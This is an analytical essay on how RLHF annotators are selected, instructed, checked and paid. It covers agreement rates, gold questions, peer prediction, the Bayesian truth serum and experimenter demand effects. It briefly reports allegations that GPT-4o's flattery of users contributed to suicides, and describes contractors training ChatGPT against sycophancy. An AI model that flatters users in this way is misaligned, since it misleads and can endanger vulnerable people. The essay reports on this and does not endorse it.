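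Crowdworkers can answer this question without approving of the rule. Someone who thinks chatbots should be free to have opinions can still see that Sparrow has stated one and that the rule forbids it. Crowdworkers gave their overall preferences in a separate task, where they picked the best of several answers. Many of them had never done the rule task, so, as Glaese and colleagues point out, they may have unknowingly chosen answers that broke the rules.

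Glaese and colleagues trained separate reward models for rules and for preferences and combined the scores when they trained Sparrow. This seems better than putting everything into one question, since the researchers could at least see which part of a score came from their rules. But crowdworkers still received guidance for the preference task. They practised on examples with official answers and explanations, and the researchers used data only from those who passed at least 75% of the comprehension checks.

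DeepMind also compared specific questions with general ones. Crowdworkers held 1,078 conversations with a model, trying to get it either to break one specific rule about harm or to say something harmful in general. Others then rated the conversations against all the rules, with two people judging each rule in each conversation. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.53 on whether the model had broken any specific rule about harm and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general rule against harmful statements.

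The specific rules probably raised agreement by leaving less room for the crowdworkers' own views. Two people can agree that a chatbot insulted someone while disagreeing about whether the insult did any harm, so the 0.53 shouldn't be read as the better measurement of what people find harmful.

What crowdworkers looked for also depended on what the researchers asked about. Those given the general instruction were less likely to try to elicit financial advice, even though the instructions listed it as an example of harm. But their conversations included at least 19 cases of harm that none of the specific harm rules covered, which the researchers could have missed if they had asked only about their own list.

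### Why the agreement rates are hard to compare

The agreement rates from these projects come from different pairs of people and different tasks, so they can't be compared directly.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Answers per question | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | Annotators with researchers | 2 | 73% |
| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | Annotators with one another | 2 | 72% |
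| Ouyang and colleagues, screened group | Annotators with one another | 4 to 9, ranked | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened group | Annotators with one another | 4 to 9, ranked | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | 2 | About 63% |
| Glaese and colleagues | Crowdworkers with one another | 3 | 67% |

Anthropic's 63% is lower than the 73% that Stiennon and colleagues found between annotators and researchers. Anthropic's looser instructions could explain the gap, but Anthropic also didn't filter people by agreement, and its crowdworkers chose their own topics, some difficult. Bai and colleagues found that people who often discussed hard subjects tended to get lower agreement scores from their peers. The 63% also comes from only about 320 comparisons, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample.

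DeepMind's 67% looks low too, but its crowdworkers chose among three answers. Random clicking would produce 33% agreement there and 50% with two answers. One rough correction is to ask how far a rate has climbed from chance towards 100%:

(agreement rate - chance rate) / (1 - chance rate)

This gives 0.26 for Anthropic's 63%, 0.46 for the 73% in OpenAI's summary project, and about 0.5 for DeepMind's 67%. So the crowdworkers who rated Sparrow agreed with each other about as well as OpenAI's carefully coached annotators agreed with their coaches.

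InstructGPT's unscreened annotators agreed with each other more than the screened ones did. This is the oddest result in the table, because Ouyang and colleagues selected the screened group partly for agreeing with the researchers, and people who agree with the same researchers might be expected to agree with each other. The groups may have judged different material, so the comparison doesn't reliably test the effect of screening. But it suggests that annotators can agree at a high rate without being selected for thinking like the requester.

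### A survey and a rulebook at once

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF combines survey research, which collects people's judgements and adds them up, with content moderation, in which workers apply a platform's rules about what to allow and what to suppress. They base this on a critical reading of OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, paying particular attention to how requesters select and instruct annotators.

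The InstructGPT instructions fit this description well. Annotators do a moderator's job when they apply the rule that harmlessness usually outweighs helpfulness, and they respond to a survey when they imagine which answer they would rather receive. The two jobs have opposite standards. A moderation manager should tell moderators which answers are correct and drop those who keep getting them wrong, but a survey researcher who did this to respondents would ruin the survey.

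D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current RLHF projects fall short in several ways when judged as surveys. One is construct validity, which means that a question measures what the researcher claims it does. If a company reports that people prefer an answer, but the annotators were judging whether it followed the guidelines, the label lacks construct validity. Another is defining the population that the respondents represent. Of the 19 InstructGPT annotators who answered a demographic survey, about a fifth were Filipino, another fifth were Bangladeshi, and roughly three-quarters were under 35. It is hard to name a population that this group represents, though they may have been excellent annotators.

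As a form of content moderation, RLHF is hard for outsiders to inspect. When a platform removes a post, the person who wrote it knows, but chatbot users don't see the alternatives that annotators marked down. D'Alonzo and colleagues conclude that companies disclose too little for outsiders to assess whether a chatbot reflects a range of values.

### Rating ChatGPT's answers in 2026

The most detailed recent account of what OpenAI asks of its annotators comes from a leak. In September, the technology news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and critique the replies (Cox, 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’*). According to International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, a contractor first summarises what the user was trying to do, then rates several versions of the answer from one to seven.

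The internal documents that Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic (less prone to flattery and easy agreement) and to stop presenting itself as human-like. According to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, contractors also check that the reply answers the question and doesn't overuse emojis, a patronising tone or "AI-speak". ChatGPT may say "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". Contractors flag obvious errors but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, so much of the rating concerns how ChatGPT sounds.

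Suppose a user shares the poem about the grandfather's boat. One reply calls it stunning, adds two emojis, and says of losing a grandfather, "I know what that's like." Another calls the poem affecting and notes that the last stanza repeats the first. Paul, who likes warmth, would give the replies a six and a four by his own taste, but under these criteria he gives them a two and a five. Ruth, who hates false praise, would have given a two and a five anyway. Paul is now applying a rule he dislikes, as Ruth did in the earlier example. A reward model trained on their ratings would learn to favour the plainer reply, whether the ratings reflect the annotators' taste or OpenAI's house style.

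The house style may well be good for users. Lawsuits allege that flattery by an earlier model, GPT-4o, contributed to several suicides. If annotators reliably marked flattery down without being told to, OpenAI would have less reason to make a rule against it. The rule may therefore be meant to correct for what people like in the moment. If so, labels that more accurately reflected annotators' approval would make ChatGPT worse.

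The ban on chatbots claiming to have human lives isn't new either. Anthropic's crowdworkers learned in 2022 not to reward a chatbot for claiming to have a son named Cody, and one of Sparrow's rules forbade it to claim feelings or opinions. When labels from three companies all favour chatbots that don't pretend to be people, the agreement could equally come from similar company rules or from a widely shared human preference.

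According to Tom's Hardware, one Project Lily contractor complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. If this one person's impression is accurate, a dataset collected over several months would mix ratings made under different guidelines. Contractors facing contradictory rules would also have to guess which one OpenAI cares about more or fall back on their own taste.

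Contractors may be unsure whose wishes to guess. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian-language account of the same report, adds that Mercor organises the work through a recruiting firm. A contractor who wants to keep the job has reason to please whoever checks the ratings, and that person may understand the guidelines differently from the people at OpenAI who wrote them.

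The companies' public statements about such work mostly concern privacy. After the report appeared, according to International Business Times, OpenAI pointed to a page on its website stating that people may review content to "improve model performance". Google tells Gemini users that humans may review some saved chats, and Anthropic has a page on the subject. Users can learn from these notices that someone may read their conversations, but not what reviewers are instructed to reward. OpenAI's instructions became public through a leak, although NVIDIA has published its guidelines in full.

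### What annotators report about their own work

Ouyang and colleagues asked their InstructGPT annotators for feedback, and 19 of about 40 replied. All 19 said that the instructions made clear what to do and that they were glad they had done the task, and 17 said the pay was fair. They had good reason to respond favorably, because their answers went to the people who had hired them and might hire them again. The survey also covered whether the work was enjoyable and whether it was repetitive, but not whether annotators agreed with the instructions, and an annotator who disagreed with them could still have found them clear.

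Contractors who talk to journalists have different incentives. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), two of the three contractors interviewed about OpenAI projects say that people have lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing at random without paying attention and sometimes deliberately picking the worst answer to sabotage the training.

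Deliberate sabotage does exactly twice as much damage as random clicking. Suppose again that 90% of annotators would choose the blunt review of the poem. A random clicker chooses it 50% of the time, which is 40 points too low, while a saboteur who picks whichever review seems worse chooses it 10% of the time, which is 80 points too low. The ratio is the same whatever the starting figure. A saboteur has to judge honestly which answer is better in order to choose the other one, so the label is the reverse of the annotator's real judgement. This was also true of Anthropic's labels for harmful answers, but here the requester doesn't know to reverse them.

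The contractor doubted that it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating answers too. That is probably right for a large pool. If one annotator in a thousand sabotages the poem comparison, the blunt review's lead in the Bradley-Terry formula stays at about 2.2 points. But about 20 crowdworkers produced most of Anthropic's early data, averaging about 4% of it each. A saboteur with that share would cut the lead to 1.9 points.

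If the contractor was telling the truth, testimony like this shows that the practice exists, but not how common it is. Some OpenAI projects involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document that Cox obtained, and four interviews can't represent them. 404 Media also finds sources by inviting contractors to get in touch, and those with a grievance are presumably more likely to do so than those who apply the guidelines without complaint.

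Annotators who don't volunteer their views are the hardest to learn about. DeepMind heard from a few by chance when it gave the crowdworkers who provoked Sparrow a text box for concerns about their well-being. Some used it to disown what they had typed, and one wrote, "please note I don't believe those." Glaese and colleagues then added a line to the instructions acknowledging that the conversations might not reflect anyone's actual beliefs. These crowdworkers had written offensive things and didn't want them taken as their own views. An annotator who gives a reply two out of seven for its emojis, but privately likes emojis, has no such reason to write in.

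## What pay and quality checks reward annotators for answering

An annotator who likes emojis but marks a reply down for them may just be protecting their income. Requesters check labels, and the results affect who gets a bonus, whose work they reject and whom they hire again. Because these checks affect pay, it's possible to work out which answer earns the most.

### Guessing the fixed answer

Suppose an annotator prefers answer B but thinks it 80% likely that the requester's fixed answer is A. One item in ten is a gold question, annotators can't tell which, and failing one costs them $2 in expected future work. Answering B then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.8 × $2 = $0.16 per item, while answering A costs 0.1 × 0.2 × $2 = $0.04. The gain from answering A is

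0.1 × $2 × (0.8 - 0.2) = $0.12 per item

The annotator will answer B only if answering sincerely is worth more than 12 cents to them. Over 500 such items, the 12 cents adds up to $60.

Which answer an annotator expects to pay best depends on their guess about the fixed answer, not on what the guidelines say or which answer is better. An annotator who expects the requester to share their view earns most by answering sincerely, and one who has no idea what the requester thinks loses nothing by doing the same. An annotator who guesses wrongly may give an answer that neither they nor the requester believes, at least until they fail some checks and revise their guess.

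The same checks also reward careful reading. Someone who clicks at random fails half the gold questions and loses an expected $0.10 per item, while a careful annotator who matches the fixed answer 95% of the time loses only $0.01. Reading properly is therefore worth $0.09 per item, which makes it worthwhile if the annotator values the extra time at less than that. The requester intends to reward care, but when annotators suspect that the requester disagrees with them about an item, the same money also rewards them for giving the answer they think the requester wants.

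Real projects check at different rates. In Community Alignment, a large preference dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 9.4% of training-phase tasks were attention tests. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), where annotators labelled comments about the July uprising in Bangladesh, the rate was 2%. At 2%, the gain from answering A in the example falls to 2.4 cents.

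Researchers check annotators against fixed answers even on questions about values. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), each set of 50 items included ten that the researchers expected native speakers to find inappropriate. They considered a language's labels satisfactory if its speakers judged more than 95% of these items inappropriate. A speaker who sincerely saw nothing wrong with several of them would have made the labels look worse.

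### Losing the work or the job

For *MultiProSE* (2025), a dataset of Arabic texts labelled for propaganda and emotion, researchers mixed 100 texts with known answers into each round and discarded all the work of any annotator who scored below 70%. The Bangladesh project instead paused annotators who fell below its threshold, retrained them on the relevant ambiguous cases and let them qualify again.

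A cut-off puts more pressure on annotators who would only just pass. If the pass mark is 70 out of 100, someone who would otherwise match 90 of the fixed answers can sincerely disagree with 20 more and still pass, but someone who would match 71 can disagree with only one more. If failing also means losing pay for past work, annotators have more to lose as the project goes on. After 500 comparisons at 50 cents each, they could lose $250 by failing the next few checks. OpenAI created a similar incentive by keeping the annotators who agreed with its researchers, even without a fine for each wrong answer.

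Retraining also affects our annotator's guess about the fixed answer. If it makes her 95% sure that the answer is A, the gain from answering A rises from 12 cents to 18.

Pay can reward annotators for submitting work that a reviewer will leave unchanged. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes a project in which annotators lost their bonus if a reviewer corrected their work, and became reviewers after three high-scoring batches. Reviewers earned more for fixing mistakes, but paid a penalty if their corrections were wrong.

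Extra checks help less when annotators adjust their effort to the pass mark. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) models a company that pays a bonus to annotators whose estimated level of care passes a test. If annotators worked equally hard whatever the rule, the company's uncertainty about who would pass would shrink exponentially with the number of checks. But annotators who know the rule have no reason to do much more than pass, so they cut their effort until they are close to the pass mark, where the test is least reliable. The uncertainty then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks, so going from 100 checks to 400 reduces it by a little over half.

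In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues find that pay which rises steadily with an annotator's score works better in theory than a single bonus. The company's loss from being unable to observe effort directly then falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so four times as many checks cut the loss to about a quarter. But if the score measures agreement with a fixed answer, this scheme also lowers an annotator's pay for every sincere disagreement, even when the annotator is in no danger of failing.

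### Paying annotators to agree

When a question has no fixed answer, requesters can compare annotators' labels with one another. Suppose a requester pays a 10-cent bonus when an annotator's label matches a randomly chosen colleague's. Ruth is comparing two reviews of a poem. She prefers the blunt one but expects 70% of her colleagues to choose the gentle one. Voting for the blunt review would earn her 3 cents on average and voting for the gentle one would earn her 7, so she votes for the gentle one. Paul has the same expectation but prefers the gentle review, so he can earn the same 7 cents by reporting his real preference.

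Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, describe the same problem among reviewers. A reviewer who thinks a submission is weak, but expects the others to accept nearly everything, earns the most by accepting it.

Annotators who try to match the majority may agree on an answer that most of them don't prefer. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer the blunt review, but all 100 believe that most of their colleagues will vote for the gentle one. All of them vote for the gentle review and collect the bonus, and the requester records perfect agreement on an answer that only 40 of them prefer. None of them would gain by switching, because they predicted the vote correctly even though they misjudged one another's preferences.

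A requester can create this incentive without mentioning a bonus. NVIDIA's vendor removed annotators who kept disagreeing with the others. Annotators who know about such a rule have a reason to choose the answer they expect most others to choose.

### Paying for honesty without a fixed answer

Economists have looked for payment rules under which the honest answer earns the most even when nobody can verify it. Many of these rules are forms of peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), their method pays each person for how well that person's report predicts a randomly chosen peer's.

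An example shows how this differs from paying for agreement. Suppose annotators who prefer the blunt review expect 40% of their colleagues to prefer it too, while those who prefer the gentle review expect only 20% to prefer the blunt one. The requester knows these figures and turns each vote into a forecast. A vote for the blunt review becomes a forecast that a colleague has a 40% chance of voting for it, and a vote for the gentle review becomes a forecast of 20%. The requester then draws a colleague at random and pays, in dollars,

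1 - (outcome - forecast)²

where the outcome is 1 if the colleague voted for the blunt review and 0 otherwise.

Ruth believes the chance is 40%. She can expect 76 cents if she votes for the blunt review and 72 cents if she votes for the gentle one, so an honest vote pays her slightly more even though she expects to be in the minority. Paul, who believes the chance is 20%, can expect 84 cents for an honest vote and 80 cents for a dishonest one.

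These figures assume that everyone else votes honestly. If everyone always votes for the gentle review, each of them earns 96 cents, and anyone who switches alone gets only 84. They also all earn more than they would by voting honestly. *Theorist Toolbox* notes the general weakness that honesty is only one of several stable outcomes, and that votes which reveal nothing can pay at least as well.

The requester also has to know the 40% and the 20% in advance. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) list this as a limitation of the original method in *Carrot and Stick*, and propose a scheme designed for comparisons that doesn't require this knowledge. Suppose Ruth compares the blunt review with the gentle one, while one colleague compares a third review, C, with the gentle review and another compares C with the blunt one. If Ruth votes for the blunt review, she receives a bonus when C beats the gentle review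 and pays a penalty when C beats the blunt one. When C loses to the gentle review she pays a penalty instead, and when it loses to the blunt one she receives a bonus. If the blunt review really is better, C should beat the gentle one more often, so Ruth's bonuses should exceed her penalties.

This works if Ruth's own impression is her best evidence of what colleagues will think. Chen, Feng and Yu assume that the two answers are equally likely to win before anyone forms an impression. But if Ruth already believes her colleagues favour warmth, she expects C to do worse against the gentle review, and she earns more by voting for the gentle one. Annotators with written guidelines and some experience of commercial chatbots often have such beliefs.

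Chen, Feng and colleagues show in their later paper that paying for agreement can encourage honesty if annotators rank several answers and are paid for each pair they order the same way as a colleague. Each honest comparison must be more likely to match the colleague's than to contradict it. They name RLHF as one possible use. Their proof that honesty pays best overall also requires that annotators can't coordinate on an outside ordering of the answers, such as always putting the left-hand one first. Shuffling the answers would prevent coordination by position, but annotators could still coordinate on which review was gentler.

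The researchers tested both schemes on simulated data or existing datasets, including one of people's preferences among kinds of sushi. These tests show how honest and dishonest answers would have scored, but not how annotators would behave if their pay depended on the scheme.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec proposed a method called the Bayesian truth serum, which asks people both for their own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

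score = log(actual share choosing the answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean is an average that multiplies numbers instead of adding them. An answer scores above zero if it is more common than people predicted. The full version also scores the predictions, which gives people a reason to predict honestly.

Suppose 40% of annotators chose the blunt review and 60% chose the gentle one. Those who chose the blunt review predicted that 35% would choose it, and those who chose the gentle one predicted 20%. The geometric mean of the predictions for the blunt review is about 25%, so it scores log(0.40/0.25), or about 0.47. For the gentle review, the geometric mean is about 74%, so it scores log(0.60/0.74), or about -0.2. The blunt review scores higher, even though fewer annotators chose it, because it was more common than predicted.

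Annotators don't know these results when they vote. But Ruth has some evidence that other people lack, which is her own preference for the blunt review. She therefore tends to think bluntness is more popular than Paul thinks it is, and she knows that people like Paul will pull the average prediction down. So she should expect her honest answer to be more common than predicted. Paul should expect the same of the gentle review, for the same reason. In this example he is wrong and gets a low score, but honesty was still his best bet.

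The proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs and updates them correctly from their own preference, so everyone who prefers the blunt review makes the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec themselves doubt this, noting that like-minded people's predictions vary a great deal and that a belief uninformed by one's own preference probably has little psychological reality. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) goes further and reports knowing of no scenario in which people can reasonably be assumed to share the same beliefs after making their observations.

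The truth serum also needs a large pool of people, which *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) calls a major drawback. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports a 2012 result that the incentive to be honest can fail with only three people. NVIDIA collected only three to five labels per pair. A requester could still use the truth serum on a few pairs shown to hundreds of annotators, but would have to pay for all those labels and predictions.

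Despite these doubts, the method did well in an experiment with real money. Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people whether they recognised 72 names and terms, a third of which didn't exist. Some participants competed for $25 prizes, which went to the third of the group with the highest truth-serum scores. In the control group, a randomly chosen third won $25. The truth-serum group claimed to recognise fewer of the fake items and about as many of the real ones. This remained true when the researchers also offered participants 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. The truth-serum group also spent longer on the questionnaire, about seven and a half minutes against six and a half.

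The researchers had told these participants that honest answers score higher and that an MIT professor invented the method, so the participants may have responded to that message rather than to the formula. But in another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, people who received payments without an explanation also claimed fewer fake items as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the payments. The method can evidently discourage false claims about oneself. These results are weaker evidence that it would bring out unpopular tastes in chatbot answers, where nobody can plant a fake item to catch a lie.

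### When the question asks for the guideline's verdict

These schemes reward an honest answer to the question the requester asked. If the question is which review is better under guidelines that put warmth first, Ruth's honest answer is the gentle one. A perfect truth serum would therefore pay Ruth for the same answer she is paid to give on the gold question. It could discourage her from clicking at random or following her colleagues' misreading of an unclear rule, but it wouldn't reveal that she prefers the blunt review.

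Changing the question to "Which review would you rather receive?" is necessary but may not be enough. Peer prediction depends on a statistical link between an annotator's private opinion and her peers' reports. *Theorist Toolbox* explains that without this link, a constant answer pays at least as well as an honest one. If an annotator expects her colleagues to keep voting by the company's rules whatever the question says, she can't use her own taste to predict their votes, and no payment based on those votes can reward her for revealing it.

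Gold questions, the simpler method, are probably better for a company that wants annotators to stand in for its own staff. The company already has a view about which answer is right, so it can write the questions and doesn't need a formula that few annotators would understand.

### Tests with paid annotators

Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) ran an early comparison of social and financial incentives in an online labour market, where workers analysed the content of written material. Workers answered more accurately when the researchers both asked them to think about their peers' responses and tied money to the result. The other incentives generally had weak effects, and results depended heavily on task difficulty.

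Thinking about peers could have helped by making workers read more carefully or by leading them to give the answer they expected from others. Both tend to improve accuracy on a question with a correct answer. On the poem, an annotator who reads more carefully may become more certain that the blunt review is better, while one who gives the answer they expect from colleagues may vote for the gentle one.

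Liu, Cai and colleagues tested gold questions in preference annotation. They recruited 90 people through the platform Prolific and asked each to pick the safer answer in nine comparisons. Two of the comparisons were checks, and annotators who got both right received a bonus worth half their base pay. For half the annotators, the checks were real gold questions, which looked like any other item. For the rest, the checks were explicit instructions to select a particular answer.

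| Type of check | Accuracy on other items, passed both checks | Accuracy on other items, failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Open instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The real gold questions separated careful from careless annotators somewhat better, but each version had only 45 annotators, who each answered seven other items. The experiment had no group without checks, so it doesn't show that either kind of check made people more careful. The researchers chose the other seven items because they had fairly clear answers, so the result doesn't apply to questions on which sincere annotators disagree.

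One of the open instructions unintentionally penalized sincere answers. A user wants to make an ex feel bad through social media, and one answer advises against it while the other explains how. The instruction was to select the answer that explains how, even though the task was to pick the safer one, so an annotator who kept to the original question lost the bonus.

Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend using an existing reward model to choose gold questions, taking the pairs on which it is most certain. This is cheap, and on most of the six datasets they examined, the model matched the recorded label for over 90% of such pairs. But a reward model learns from earlier labels. If earlier annotators guessed that the company wanted warmth, the model may score warm answers higher with high confidence, and new annotators would have to choose those answers to earn their bonus. The researchers suggest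 that human experts could filter the candidates, which would help if the experts didn't share the bias.

Labels on closely matched pairs are much harder to check. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many of an annotator's labels an expert would have to inspect to tell careful work from careless work. For three of the four datasets, the expert would need to inspect between 100 and 500 labels, because most of the pairs had no clear winner. They point out that a company willing to pay experts for that much checking might as well have them do the annotation.

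Their formula for agreement explains why. Let p be the chance that a careful annotator picks the blunt review and q the chance that the expert does. They agree with probability

pq + (1 - p)(1 - q)

If a careful annotator and the expert each have a 95% chance of picking the blunter of two reviews, they agree about 90% of the time, whereas someone clicking at random agrees with the expert 50% of the time. If both chances are 60%, the careful annotator agrees only 52% of the time and is almost impossible to tell from the random clicker. If an annotator with unusual taste has a 10% chance of picking the blunter review and the expert has a 90% chance, they agree only 18% of the time, so the annotator scores far worse than the random clicker despite answering sincerely.

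Liu, Wang and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice and checking whether they give the same label both times. Ruth can pass by choosing the blunter answer both times and Paul by choosing the gentler one, and neither has to guess what anyone else thinks. The researchers calculate that this test usually needs fewer checks than comparison with an expert. However, it assumes that careless annotators choose at random each time. Someone who always picks the longer answer would pass, as would someone who consistently picks what they think the company wants. The test doesn't stop annotators from guessing what the company wants, but they earn nothing extra by doing so.

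### Which items the checks suit

The strongest argument for checks is the poor data that gets through without them. Researchers removed more than 350 annotators from the Community Alignment project for failing several quality or performance checks, and Lambert expects buyers of preference data to discard a larger share of the early batches because of poor quality. Yet *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of papers that used people to evaluate long generated texts, found that only 6% of the papers filtered out bad data and only 22% described any procedure for ensuring quality.

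This defence holds for items that any attentive person would answer the same way. If one review of the poem criticises a stanza that isn't there, an annotator who calls that review more accurate has probably not read the poem. The defence also holds when the requester only wants to know what clear guidelines imply, but not when the requester wants the annotator's own opinion.

Filtering by disagreement can even remove honest annotators with minority opinions instead of spammers, as *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) found when it tested three common filters on fairly subjective tasks. Such filters tend to assume that spammers answer more randomly than everyone else, but the spammers were often less random, and most resembled good annotators. In building *CEI* (2026), a test of how well language models understand implied meaning, researchers flagged annotators who gave the same emotion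 to more than 80% of their scenarios, but didn't treat low agreement as evidence of poor work. Even so, when two of three annotators agreed on a flagged scenario, the majority's label became the official answer.

Automated work is harder to catch than careless work. The clearest items make the best gold questions, but a language model is also most likely to get them right, so an annotator who pastes them into a chatbot may pass every check. The Community Alignment researchers also audited annotators' written reasons and removed people for copying and pasting or for suspected use of AI. Such audits depend on a reviewer's suspicion, and a reviewer could also suspect a fluent human writer.

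Requesters could limit the damage by telling annotators what the checks cover. Gold questions work best when they look like ordinary items, but this resemblance also leads annotators to guess at a fixed answer to questions of taste, which may not have one. If our annotator believed that 1% of such questions were checks, instead of 10%, answering sincerely would cost them 1.2 cents per item instead of 12. Some annotators would then be tempted to click at random on questions of taste, but the requester could catch many of them by repeating a few of those comparisons.

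## Experiments on whether online participants try to please researchers

People may give the answer they think a researcher wants even when they are paid nothing extra for it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on student volunteers and, more recently, on people recruited through online platforms that also supply crowdworkers to AI projects.

### Orne's obedient volunteers

In one informal test by the psychologist Martin Orne, an experimenter asked two groups of people to do five push-ups. Acquaintances who had agreed to do the experimenter a favour typically replied "Why?", while people who had agreed to take part in a short experiment typically replied "Where?"

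For his research on hypnosis, Orne (1962, *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*) wanted a task so dull that people who weren't hypnotised would soon refuse to continue. Participants received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions. The experimenter took away their watches, told them to keep working, and said he would return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up before they did. In a second version, participants picked up a card after each sheet, and every card had instructions to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They still tended to continue for several hours. When the experimenter asked about it afterwards, they gave explanations such as that they thought it was a test of endurance.

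Each group had only three or four people, so these results are closer to anecdotes than to measurements. They also concern obedience to explicit instructions, which is comparable to an annotator following a guideline they find pointless. Orne used the idea of the "good subject" to explain why participants go further and guess at unstated wishes. Student volunteers tend to want the study to work because they hope it will contribute to science, and many asked at the end, "Did I ruin the experiment?" On this account, participants try to work out the experiment's true purpose and then behave in a way that supports the hypothesis.

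Participants guess what researchers want from cues that Orne named demand characteristics. These include campus rumours, the wording of the recruitment notice, the laboratory and the experimenter's manner. The procedure itself can also be a cue. If researchers give the same test before and after a treatment, nearly anyone can guess that they expect a change. An annotator who sees two reviews of a poem that differ mainly in warmth can similarly guess that the company is interested in warmth.

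Two of Orne's observations help explain why demand effects are hard to detect by asking people. He observed that participants mostly aren't conscious of playing the good subject, so an annotator could sincerely deny having tried to please anyone. He also described a "pact of ignorance". Participants know that if they admit to having seen through a study, the researcher may have to throw out their data, and neither side wants that. Annotators who suspect that guessing is against the rules have a similar reason to keep quiet about it.

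Orne also suspected that cues work best when they are not obvious. Participants who are fully aware of what the experimenter expects may lean the other way to be honest. If so, a company that makes its preferences too obvious could push some annotators away from them.

### Putting bounds on the uninfluenced answer

Nobody can directly observe how participants would have answered if they had no wish to please, but economists can estimate a range by exaggerating the influence in both directions. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2018) applies this method to tasks such as the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. The experimenters tell one random group that they expect people to give more than they normally would, and another that they expect people to give less. The two groups' average gifts are an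 upper and a lower bound on the average gift of people under no influence.

This depends on two assumptions. The first is that hints don't push the average the wrong way, as they would if many participants were "defiers" who do the opposite of what the researcher wants. The second is that each hint is strong enough to outweigh any cues already in the study.

The second assumption is easier to see with the formula that de Quidt and colleagues use for beliefs. Let a belief about the researcher's wishes run from -1, certainty that they want a low answer, to +1, certainty that they want a high one, with 0 for no idea. If the study's existing cues alone would produce the belief b, and the hint alone would produce the belief t, then together they produce

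(b + t) / (1 + b × t)

If annotators already lean towards thinking that the company wants the gentle review (b = 0.3), a hint in the other direction with t = -0.6 moves them to about -0.37. They now think the company wants bluntness, so they will favour the blunt review more than they would have uninfluenced. A weaker hint with t = -0.2 leaves them at about +0.11. Both groups then still lean towards the gentle review to please the company, and the uninfluenced answer lies outside the bounds. Stronger hints are therefore safer, but they produce wider, less informative bounds.

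In a 2017 version of the paper, de Quidt and colleagues show why the seemingly simpler approach of telling participants that there are no right or wrong answers isn't guaranteed to work. Unless participants find the assurance completely convincing, they weigh it against the other cues and end up somewhere between their first guess about what the researchers want and no guess at all. If participants are used to deception (one of Orne's said "Psychologists always lie!") and ignore what researchers tell them, hints in opposite directions also lose their effect.

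De Quidt and colleagues ran seven experiments with about 19,000 people, roughly 16,000 from Mechanical Turk and 3,000 from a panel that matched the US population on age, income, gender and region. Each person completed one of eleven standard tasks, such as investing money, dividing it, or pressing two keys alternately for ten minutes. The researchers measured the gap between the two hint groups in standard deviations, which describe how much individual answers vary.

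| | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "We expect that participants who are shown these instructions will..." | "You will do us a favor if you..." |
| Average gap between the groups | 0.13 standard deviations | 0.6 standard deviations |
| Range across tasks | About 0 to 0.29 | 0.23 to 1.06 |
| Dictator game: how much less people gave after the "less" hint than after the "more" hint | 17% | 42% |
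| Dictator game: share who thought the researchers wanted large gifts, after each hint | 54% and 23% | 65% and 24% |

With the weak hints, the gap was not statistically distinguishable from zero in most tasks. The researchers conclude that demand effects in typical experiments are probably modest, because ordinary studies rarely contain a cue as plain as an open statement of the expected result.

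According to a World Bank blog post on the paper, standard deviations can mislead readers about whether an effect is modest. Converting them into votes helps. Suppose annotators' leanings between two reviews follow a bell curve, and they would split evenly without hints. If opposite hints moved the curve by equal amounts, a gap of 0.13 standard deviations would mean that about 53% chose the gentle review when hinted toward it and 47% when hinted away from it. With a gap of 0.6, those shares would be about 62% and 38%.

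The bottom row of the table may matter most for annotation. Weak and strong hints changed participants' beliefs about what the researchers wanted about equally, but strong hints changed their behaviour far more. Many people evidently understood what the researchers expected but did little about it until the researchers asked for a favour. A company's guidelines are more like that request than like a hint about what researchers expect, because they tell annotators what to reward.

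In a further experiment, people played the dictator or investment game once without a hint, then again with a strong one. About 65% moved in the direction the researchers had asked for, 30% didn't change their answer, and 5% moved the opposite way, too few to invalidate the bounds. In the key-pressing task, de Quidt and colleagues estimate that being certain that the researchers wanted high effort motivated people about as much as a 20% increase in their piece rate of one cent per 100 points.

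### Experiments in which hints changed little

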